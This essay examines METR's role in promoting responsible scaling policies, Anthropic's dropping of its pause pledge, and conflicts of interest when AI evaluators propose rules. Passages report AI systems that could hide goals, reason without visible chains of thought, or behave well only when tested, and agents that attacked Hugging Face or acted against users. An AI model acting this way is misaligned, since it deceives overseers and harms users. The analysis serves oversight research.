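| Meaning of adoption | a signal that the developer "will in fact identify" when scaling is too dangerous | ideally, a signal of how likely the developer is to identify this |

METR had already expressed hope on its September page for standards, third-party audits and regulation based on evaluations, so in October it changed its emphasis without reversing its position. The phrase "middle ground" had drawn particular criticism. Some critics thought it made a moratorium look unrealistic by placing its supporters at one extreme, opposite people who had no worries at all. They argued that the chances of strong regulation depend partly on what respected groups describe as realistic. An evaluator that calls a policy pragmatic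 may therefore make the alternatives less likely to be adopted, even without arguing against them.

The critics also thought METR was describing a better policy than any company had written. A good RSP would list specific tests, the results that would trigger a response, and safeguards that people had reason to expect would work. Anthropic's existing policy left much of this for later, especially for the most dangerous systems. A politician who heard about the good version might assume that companies already had it. METR said in its revision that it had designed RSPs for companies rather than policymakers. However, its notes to the page cited a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a press release from a California state senator, both of which discussed responsible scaling.

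The day before the revision, Siméon Campos (2023) criticized RSPs more broadly in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He thought they lacked core parts of ordinary risk management, understated the danger and let companies promise more than they delivered. He wanted developers to start from established risk-management practice instead, and suggested renaming RSPs "voluntary safety commitments". Even Christiano had doubts about the original name. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he estimated that a very good RSP could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but accepted that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it still caused a 1% risk of extinction.

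Christiano replied to the critics that RSPs would make effective regulation more likely by giving governments information about existing practice, giving the public something definite to criticise, and building experience that regulators could use. He said he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had expected them to make regulation harder. He also thought a durable, well-enforced global pause that covered computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but would be politically difficult and have major drawbacks. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because hardware would continue to improve and development might move to countries with laxer rules. He acknowledged that he was not an expert on policy, but said people with more expertise had generally told him that RSPs would help.

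Evan Hubinger (2023), a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, gave a different answer in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who calls for a pause must have some idea of when it should end, and should press companies and governments to write that condition into RSPs. He thought tests of what a model could do if it tried were already reliable enough to hold back development in the near term. No one yet had a reliable test of what a model would try to do. Once models became capable of taking over, developers would have to show they understood them well enough to rule out hidden aims, or stop development. He thought companies would accept this more readily than an immediate pause because it threatened only future profits.

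Hubinger's plan depended on governments making RSPs compulsory, because a company can rewrite conditions it sets for itself. At the start of 2025, a commenter looking back on his post thought that RSPs might be "pauses done right" if international regulation backed them, but not if they were voluntary. The commenter thought such regulation was unlikely to come soon.

Other critics accused many supporters of RSPs of privately wanting all progress towards more general AI to stop, while talking more loudly about RSPs. Several people, including Karnofsky, responded by making their views public. He wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause now, and presented RSPs as a compromise with people who disagreed. METR noted in its revision that its staff had varying views on regulation and pauses, and linked to statements by Christiano and by Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals. METR as an organization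 therefore supported RSPs without committing itself to a global pause. But proposing a compromise was difficult because readers wanted to know what the evaluators really believed, which they had less reason to ask when the evaluators reported a test score.

### From company policy to law

In September 2023, METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Since the companies used different names, people began to call these documents frontier safety policies.

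Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the levels at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. These commitments recognisably followed METR's template, including its provision for stopping development.

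Governments then wrote parts of the template into law and official guidance. In July 2025 the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, companies with the most advanced models are expected to write a safety and security framework and to assess and reduce serious risks. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

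METR can't claim all the credit for this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic believes its own RSP prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs, and led to the requirements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The two accounts are compatible, since METR and Anthropic promoted the same idea, but no one can say how quickly it would have spread without either of them.

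The laws also adopted only part of METR's proposal. They mostly require developers to have a framework, disclose it and follow it. In early 2026 Karnofsky judged that governments had not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause in particular circumstances. In his experience, policymakers cared a great deal about whether a precaution would slow companies down much, so it was easier to require what developers already did. This gives some support to METR's argument that voluntary policies can prepare the way for regulation. It also supports the critics, because what companies had volunteered to do influenced what governments were willing to ask.

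### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original RSP contained the central promise of METR's scheme, that the company would stop training more powerful systems, and refuse to deploy them, if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, published in February 2026. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor described the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

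Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* gives the company's fuller argument that if careful developers stopped on their own, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Futurism found this an inadequate excuse for giving up the pledge, and pointed out that Anthropic also risked losing a $200 million Pentagon contract.

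METR had foreseen part of Anthropic's problem. On its 2023 page, it warned that RSPs could increase the risk if cautious developers slowed down while reckless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that an RSP could let a developer continue if the danger from competitors was unacceptably high and the developer had tried every other way to reduce it, including campaigning intensively for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead changed the general rule in advance, and Karnofsky, who led the revision, said he did not think current AI systems posed a high risk of catastrophe.

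Karnofsky thought the old RSP had done some good. For instance, it had made Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons, because it gave many departments a common goal that the company had stated publicly. But he also described two weaknesses in the plan that METR had proposed and he had helped develop.

METR's table of responses had no row for a test that leaves the level of risk unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of a model helping people make such weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky called this gap a "grey zone" and expected developers to stay in it for a long time. He feared that a company that paused there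 would look alarmist and persuade nobody else to slow down.

The other weakness was that the consequences of a result put pressure on the people assessing it. Anthropic's higher thresholds seemed to require security that could withstand attacks by states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in the time available except by pausing, possibly for years, or by slowing down almost as much. Finding that a model crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have meant a very costly delay for Anthropic. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards would be good enough. He did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

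Karnofsky is not a neutral source, since he promoted the original idea, led the revision, and worked for the company that benefited from it. Still, his admission about pressure is worth taking seriously because it doesn't flatter his employer. It also shows a drawback of proposals that attach consequences to test results. If a test result can trigger a pause, a developer has a reason to improve its safeguards, but also a reason to hope that the test finds nothing.

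Version 3.0 therefore separated several tasks that the old policy had combined. Anthropic now recommends what the whole industry should do to keep risks low, sets its own safety goals in a public roadmap, and publishes reports on the risks of its models. METR has reviewed some of these reports. Anthropic still measures and reports, but it no longer commits to pausing in response to a particular finding.

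Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He credited Anthropic with admitting the change before the promises came due. In response to such criticism, Karnofsky said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a main goal of RSPs, and that he had always expected companies to revise them. But METR had asked directly on its 2023 page whether a developer was prepared to pause, so readers had good reason to take pausing seriously. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

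Anthropic paused releases even after dropping its pledge. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. The old pledge had covered training as well as release, and had told outsiders in advance what should lead to a pause. The events of 2026 suggest that a developer may pause without having promised to, and may drop a promise to pause before it needs to keep it.

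### From recommending to indexing

METR now presents its role in frontier safety policy differently. It keeps an index of the policies that companies have published, including a later version of Anthropic's RSP, and warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. It hopes that making the policies easy to find will help people discuss, compare and criticise them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a series of reports METR began in 2024, describes what the policies share.

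METR has also written two example frameworks, one for developers whose systems are not yet at the frontier. Companies could copy the text, but METR describes both examples as "illustrative only" and says they are not recommendations. In 2023, by contrast, it offered sample language in a guide to what a good RSP should contain.

Despite this contrast, the index fits METR's original plan fairly well. In 2023 METR predicted that once several developers had RSPs, third parties would compare and criticise them, and the policies would improve as a result. METR is now one of those third parties. It can point out that a company's policy lacks a commitment other companies have made, without arguing that the company should add it, though readers may well draw that conclusion themselves.

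METR still does some policy work. It offers to help companies that are considering a frontier safety policy, and its 2023 page remains online with the judgement that widespread adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. A company that asks for help will presumably want to know which safeguards METR considers adequate, and METR can hardly answer without making a recommendation.

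## Conflicts of interest when the measurer proposes the rules

METR advises AI developers on their frontier safety policies and reviews the risk reports that some of them write, according to its home page, *Featured Research*. US law prohibits an accounting firm from designing a listed company's financial software and then auditing its accounts. METR is not an accounting firm and takes no payment from developers, but the comparison shows why a measurer that proposes rules might have a conflict of interest.

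The worry can be put as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An evaluator that proposes a policy has a stake in that policy.
2. The stake can bend what the evaluator measures or reports.
3. Outsiders cannot check whether it has done so.
4. Outsiders should therefore trust the evaluator's findings less.

### Does a stake make findings less trustworthy?

An evaluator can have a non-financial stake in a policy. If METR recommends a policy that fails, METR looks foolish, and it may lose influence or donors by admitting the failure. A defender of METR can reply that most of this stake would exist even if METR kept quiet. METR's founders were worried about losing control of AI before they wrote about RSPs, and staying silent would not have made them less worried. By proposing a policy, they disclosed a view that readers would otherwise have had to guess. This reply works well for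 beliefs but less well for reputation, because an unpublished opinion is easier to change.

There is some evidence that a stake in pleasing a client can bias findings. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that empirical work on financial auditing shows a systematic bias towards what management wants to hear. They blame incentives such as dependence on one client, shares in the client, and the hope of a later job there. The effect of a stake in a policy is less predictable. Suppose METR wanted RSPs to look good. An alarming test result would make safety policies seem urgent, but a reassuring one would suggest that companies with such policies had the danger under control. A critic would therefore need to know which result METR preferred before deciding which way to correct its figures.

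This objection doesn't remove the risk, because an evaluator could lean one way in one report and the other way in the next. The choice of scoring rule for GPT-5.6 Sol would have allowed either. A stake can also affect what an evaluator tests. If its policy ties safeguards to biological weapons and autonomous replication, it has a reason to keep studying those dangers and neglect others. The overall picture would then be lopsided even if every result it published were accurate.

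Outsiders could reanalyse METR's second trial of programmers, but not its November 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the full report ran to about 100 pages, and that METR could respond to Anthropic's redactions only by telling readers that they existed, what access it had, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the public version omits most of the reasoning behind this number. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

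Anthropic required this secrecy to protect information that could help its competitors, not because of METR's policy work. An evaluator with no opinions about policy would have had to accept the same terms or give up the study. But readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on what they know about the evaluator, so its policy views matter most in its confidential work.

Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that people should trust every finding less. A known bias makes some findings weaker evidence and others stronger. Imagine one evaluator who is right about 90% of models, whether they are dangerous or safe, and another who leans towards alarm:

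| | Unbiased evaluator | Evaluator who leans towards alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reports danger when the model is dangerous | 90% | 95% |
| Reports danger when the model is safe | 10% | 30% |
| How many times likelier a report of danger is if the model is dangerous | 9 | about 3 |
| How many times likelier a report of safety is if the model is safe | 9 | 14 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. The alarmist's report of danger is weaker evidence than the unbiased evaluator's, but its report of safety is stronger evidence, because the alarmist calls only 5% of dangerous models safe. So a reader who thinks METR is too inclined to worry should give more weight to its agreement with Anthropic that a risk is low. A reader who thinks METR is too close to Anthropic should be most impressed when the two disagree. Only a reader who suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction has reason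 to discount all of METR's findings.

### The auditor's five threats

Accountants have dealt with conflicts of interest for much longer than AI evaluators have. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants lists five threats to an accountant's objectivity, all of which have rough equivalents in AI evaluation:

| Threat | For an accountant | For an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the accountant's judgement | The evaluator recommends rules that would bring it work, access or donations |
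| Self-review | The accountant relies on earlier work by the same firm without judging it properly | The evaluator reviews a policy it helped to design, or relies on its own earlier tests |
| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's position so strongly that objectivity suffers | The evaluator defends a developer in public and then tests its models |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client | The evaluator's staff have worked closely with the people whose claims they review |
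| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from being objective | The developer can withdraw access if it dislikes a finding |

Under the code, an accountant who finds a serious threat has to remove it, reduce it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. The accountant must also consider what a reasonable and informed outsider would think.

Proposing a policy doesn't fit neatly under any of the five threats. The advocacy threat seems closest, but it covers accountants who promote a client's or employer's position, and METR was promoting its own. The proposal could create a self-review threat if METR later has to judge how well the policy works, and a self-interest threat if the policy creates demand for METR's services.

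American law is stricter than the code about some of these threats because of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned slightly more from consulting and other work for Enron than from the audit. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored the fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, bans a firm that audits a listed company from selling it certain other services at the same time, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal audit work and management functions. The company's audit committee must approve in advance any service that the law still permits, such as tax advice.

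The ban still lets an accounting firm consult for companies it doesn't audit and tell Congress what it thinks accounting law should be. A similar rule for AI would stop an evaluator from writing Anthropic's safety policy and then reviewing Anthropic's compliance with it, but would let METR publish a template for any company to use. It is less clear whether the rule would allow METR's private advice to developers. METR's home page doesn't name the developers it has advised, so a reader can't tell from it how far they overlap with the developers whose reports METR reviews.

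The analogy with auditing is also imperfect. Most auditors depend on their clients for fees, while METR depends on developers for access. This can create a similar pressure, since an evaluator with no access has little to evaluate, but an evaluator with other funding can survive a quarrel with a developer. When a commenter compared AI assessors with Arthur Andersen, Buck agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning" but said Redwood Research mostly avoided it. He said it would be a "bummer" if developers stopped working with Redwood, but it would not threaten the organization's existence.

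An auditor checks accounts against detailed standards that somebody else has written. AI evaluation has no agreed standards of this kind, and the people who know most about testing are among the few who could write them. Accounting was once in a similar position. In the United States, a board of mostly practising accountants set accounting standards until 1973, when an independent body took over. The profession kept writing auditing standards until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave that job to a new oversight board. This history is a reason to tolerate evaluators who propose rules while the field is young, and to expect them to hand over the job later.

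Auditing rules mainly guard against auditors who are too lenient with their clients. An evaluator with a policy to promote might instead exaggerate a danger, and a ban on selling services to developers would not prevent that.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

If self-review has distorted METR's judgement, the effect should be easiest to see in its dealings with Anthropic, whose RSP is descended from the idea that METR helped develop. Anthropic described its first report on sabotage, from 2025, as practice for obligations it might later have under that policy. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026:

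| Date of review | What METR reviewed |
|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| 12 March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report |
| 20 October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August 2026 risk report |
| 5 November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August 2026 risk report |

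For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the unredacted draft and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model to make its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, look more innocent. Anthropic at first replied that training had put only negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was useful because Anthropic's argument relied partly on people being able to spot bad intentions in what the model wrote.

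METR's main disagreement was about the same subject. It thought Opus 4 could in theory reason about misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything down. The model might also recognise a test this way and behave well only because it was being tested, so METR thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests and monitoring would reveal hidden goals. METR also disputed smaller points. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks partly because people could easily trick it into breaking its rules, which METR considered barely relevant. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, largely because the model's abilities were so limited.

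METR had some influence on the report it was judging. A few of its staff had commented informally on earlier drafts, and Anthropic made further changes during the formal review. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9. METR might think better of a report after Anthropic had taken its advice. Referees of scientific papers have the same problem, however, and METR disclosed its part in the process. It would be worse for a company to publish mistakes that its reviewer had already found.

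People at the two organizations also knew each other well. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea of RSPs, co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Accountants call this kind of relationship a familiarity threat, though it doesn't prove anything about what METR's reviewers thought of his arguments.

METR was much harsher in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was therefore very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in the survey:

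- The lowest answer that people could give was that the model had less than a 50% chance of replacing such a researcher within three months. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- The survey's introduction told employees that it would help to rule "out or in" a higher level of risk under Anthropic's policy. One table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
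- Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them, and not the others, to clarify what they meant.
- METR's own research had shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

One of the five participants never directly answered whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no and reported that none of the participants thought the model met it. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review. It also wrote an updated review that omits this criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it advised people to read the original.

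METR said that it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a field of research. Relying on its own tests is closer to what accountants call self-review than METR's connection with RSPs is. If those tests had missed an important ability, METR's review could have repeated the mistake, although the model's public record provided a partial check.

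In both reviews, METR judges whether Anthropic has explained its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supports each claim, and whether the claim is true, but not whether Anthropic's RSP is a good policy. In the pilot review, the policy comes up only in passing, for instance when METR asks whether any employee has reported a breach of it. The May 2026 review appeared less than three months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but METR didn't discuss whether dropping it was wise. METR's recommendations were about gathering better evidence, such as surveying more people and letting them give any percentage.

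One point in the May review comes close to a criticism of the policy itself. Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, and METR replied that the danger might come sooner. Progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. This implies that full automation is the wrong place to draw a line, though METR presented it as a gap in the argument about Opus 4.6.

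METR has therefore mostly avoided reviewing its own idea, so self-review is less of a threat than it first appears. But METR knows a great deal about how RSPs were supposed to work and has seen confidential evidence of how Anthropic applies its own RSP. If METR judges only the claims made under the policy, readers don't get its opinion on whether the policy is working.

The two questions were harder to separate in November 2026. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic had set itself a threshold, which it would reach when AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It planned to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by then. In August it reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine this claim. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,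 research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

A threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, based on her reading of METR's report and the RSP, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood relative to the policy.

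METR could have protected the reputation of company safety policies by accepting Anthropic's claim, but it publicly contradicted the company. This is evidence that METR is not too lenient with Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence against a general tendency to worry. A reader who suspects METR of wanting to cause alarm could take the finding as confirmation, although Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

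### Pressure from the company under review

No policy belief could explain how much power Anthropic had over the May 2026 review. Under a non-disclosure agreement it could remove sensitive information, and because METR was still piloting the process, it could also veto publication, but it did neither. METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was working on a review, so outsiders could at least have asked what happened to it if Anthropic had blocked it. METR says it wants future agreements to give companies a say only over redactions. It had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, none of which had a right to approve it.

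A veto can affect what a reviewer writes even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows the company could use it if sufficiently displeased. Nothing in the May review suggests that METR softened its criticism for this reason, but readers had no version written by a reviewer free from that threat to compare it with.

The reviewed company usually also chooses its reviewer. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board and is supposed to represent the public benefit. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but did not, and thinks it should next time. If the trust picked the reviewer, METR would have less reason to worry that a harsh review might keep it from being invited back.

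Pressure can also reach the people an evaluator relies on for information. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators could lose evidence without anyone threatening them directly.

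All of this would also be a problem for an evaluator that never proposed policies, and possibly a bigger one, because that evaluator couldn't publicly recommend a law giving it a right of access.

### Who gains from more evaluation

Evaluators often recommend more evaluation, which they would often carry out themselves. This is the clearest case of self-interest, though the interest need not be financial. One test of such a recommendation is whether it would still make sense if the evaluator who made it got none of the work.

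METR published its proposal for independent investigations of AI incidents on 28 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It wanted investigators to establish how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggested that a narrower one might give the public the basic facts sooner. The Decoder noted that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

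METR soon gained work and access of the kind it had recommended, along with new money to pay for it. In mid-August, it announced that donors had committed about $71 million, and it named incident investigations among the projects the money would support. On 26 August, it published its findings on the Hugging Face attack jointly with Redwood Research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR then began investigating similar incidents at Anthropic. The timing doesn't show that the proposal caused any of this, since OpenAI had an embarrassing incident to explain and METR was an obvious group to ask.

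The proposal also passes the test. At least a week went by between the agents' first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, which is a good reason to want outside investigators, whether or not METR is among them. But the test shows only that a proposal has some merit, not that the proposer has weighed the drawbacks fairly. An organization that enjoys investigating incidents may underestimate how much of the company's staff time an investigation takes. The same caution applies to METR's recommendation in the Frontier Risk Report that the whole industry adopt periodic third-party assessments.

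The September 2026 proposal for embedded evaluators was different because it came from the companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies with employee-like access, and named METR as a suitable choice. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. METR therefore stood to gain, but its own published proposals had called for periodic assessments and investigations.

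Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work at Anthropic's expense. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The signatories' organizations could benefit if this rule excluded a large competitor. But the rule is close to the one Congress imposed on accounting firms after Enron, and it is no less reasonable because the signatories could benefit from it.

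The evaluators and the companies then disagreed about publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people with knowledge of the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

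On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Anthropic has no veto, can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and can't stop METR from complaining publicly that it has removed too much. The METR team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who are collaborating with Anthropic on other projects. This separation reduces the risk of self-review, since the team is less likely to be checking the work of colleagues with whom it shares everything. However, working in Anthropic's offices exposes the team to a greater familiarity threat than reviewers face when they only exchange documents with the company.

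Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies, which have no uniform rules to follow.

Legislation could reduce this imbalance, but it also creates a market for audits. The annual audits in Illinois's SB 315 would give auditors regular work and make it harder for companies to do without them. Commercial firms such as Accenture stand to gain the most financially. METR would mainly gain access, unless it changed its rule against taking payment from developers. California's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. Registration would add paperwork, but it could also give established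 evaluators an official status that newcomers lack.

METR's list of updates includes its replies to several federal consultations but no post about either bill. This is weak evidence that METR did not campaign for the bills, because an organization can talk to legislators without publishing anything. Both proposals also make sense without METR. Enron's shareholders needed an honest audit whoever carried it out, and the public has a similar interest in honest audits of AI developers' safety claims.

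### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

A 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047 involved an ordinary financial interest. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization co-sponsored the bill. The version that reached the governor would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. While the legislature was considering the bill, Hendrycks held a stake in Gray Swan, a new company that sold tools for testing and securing AI systems. Opponents said he was promoting a law that could enrich his own company, either through audits or through sales to developers that needed to comply.

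Hendrycks responded by giving up his stake. He said he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the billionaire venture capitalists who opposed the bill to prove their motives were as pure by doing the same. He had a point, since investors in AI companies could lose money if the bill raised those companies' costs. But their conflict of interest didn't cancel his. People generally expect investors to defend their investments, whereas the Center for AI Safety presents itself as a nonprofit that studies and reduces risk.

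Hendrycks ended the financial threat to his independence when he sold the stake, but he sold it only after opponents had complained. An auditor with shares in a client would have to sell them before starting work. The sale also left open whether the stake had influenced him earlier. It did not change his belief in the bill or remove any reputational stake he had in it, and those are the interests he shares with METR.

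The dispute had little bearing on whether the audit requirement was a good idea. Legislators could have judged a yearly audit without knowing who owned Gray Swan or whether it sold any products. They would have found it harder to judge, in the same way, a test result from the Center for AI Safety that they had no means of repeating.

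## Whether policy proposals cost a measurer its credibility

An evaluator's policy work may lead people to distrust its findings, with or without good reason. Researchers have run experiments on a similar question, how the public reacts to scientists who advocate. They usually write several versions of a message, show each participant one at random, and ask how much the participant trusts the sender. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in trust between the groups most likely comes from the message.

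### Scientists who recommend a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues introduced 1,235 Americans to an invented climate expert, Dr Dave Wilson. Each participant read his biography and one Facebook post. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes the six posts:

1. A recent finding about the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere
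2. The finding, with information about the risks of climate change
3. The pros and cons of two policies
4. A call for action on climate change, without saying what action
5. A call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants
6. A call to build more nuclear power plants

In Pielke's terms, Wilson was an honest broker in the post about two policies and an issue advocate when he called for particular measures. Participants found him about equally credible in every version except the one on nuclear power, where his credibility fell only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Kotcher's team noted that just over half of Americans polled in 2014 opposed new nuclear plants, and thought some readers might have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power. People could similarly suspect an evaluator of publishing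 alarming results to promote a rule it already wanted.

The experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust. If the six groups were equal, each had about 200 people, and a simple comparison between groups of that size will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Participants also saw only a post promoting an interview, not the interview itself. One of Kotcher's co-authors points out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson was an older white man, who may be able to advocate more than other scientists without losing credibility. Conservatives found him less credible whether he advocated or not. Eos adds that people might have reacted differently to an institution, which matters for METR. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings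 but, in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), warned scientists not to treat them as a "green light" to say anything.

Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) used Dr Wilson again in *Controversy matters* to test how much the effect on his credibility depends on the proposal. In the study, 2,453 American adults read an extract from a newspaper article by him about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger, another added a mild proposal, and a third added a contentious one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and the contentious one was a law requiring every American to have a flu shot each year.

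Participants rated Wilson's competence, honesty and other qualities on an eight-point scale. The table shows how each proposal changed his average rating compared with the version without a proposal. The changes come from the tables in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), which the researchers published after finding errors in their data. The last column shows how contentious a separate group had rated the third version's proposal on a five-point scale.

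| Topic | Mild proposal | Contentious proposal | How contentious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 (not significant) | −0.38 | 4.10 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 (not significant) | 3.82 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) | 3.50 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 | 3.17 |

No mild proposal clearly lowered Wilson's credibility, and two raised it. Among the contentious ones, compulsory flu shots lowered it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while limits on building near the coast raised it. The most contentious proposal lowered his credibility the most and the least contentious one didn't lower it, but four topics are too few to establish a pattern. Beall and colleagues thought the particular measure mattered more than how contentious it was. Compulsory flu shots affect everybody, whereas few people own land on the coast.

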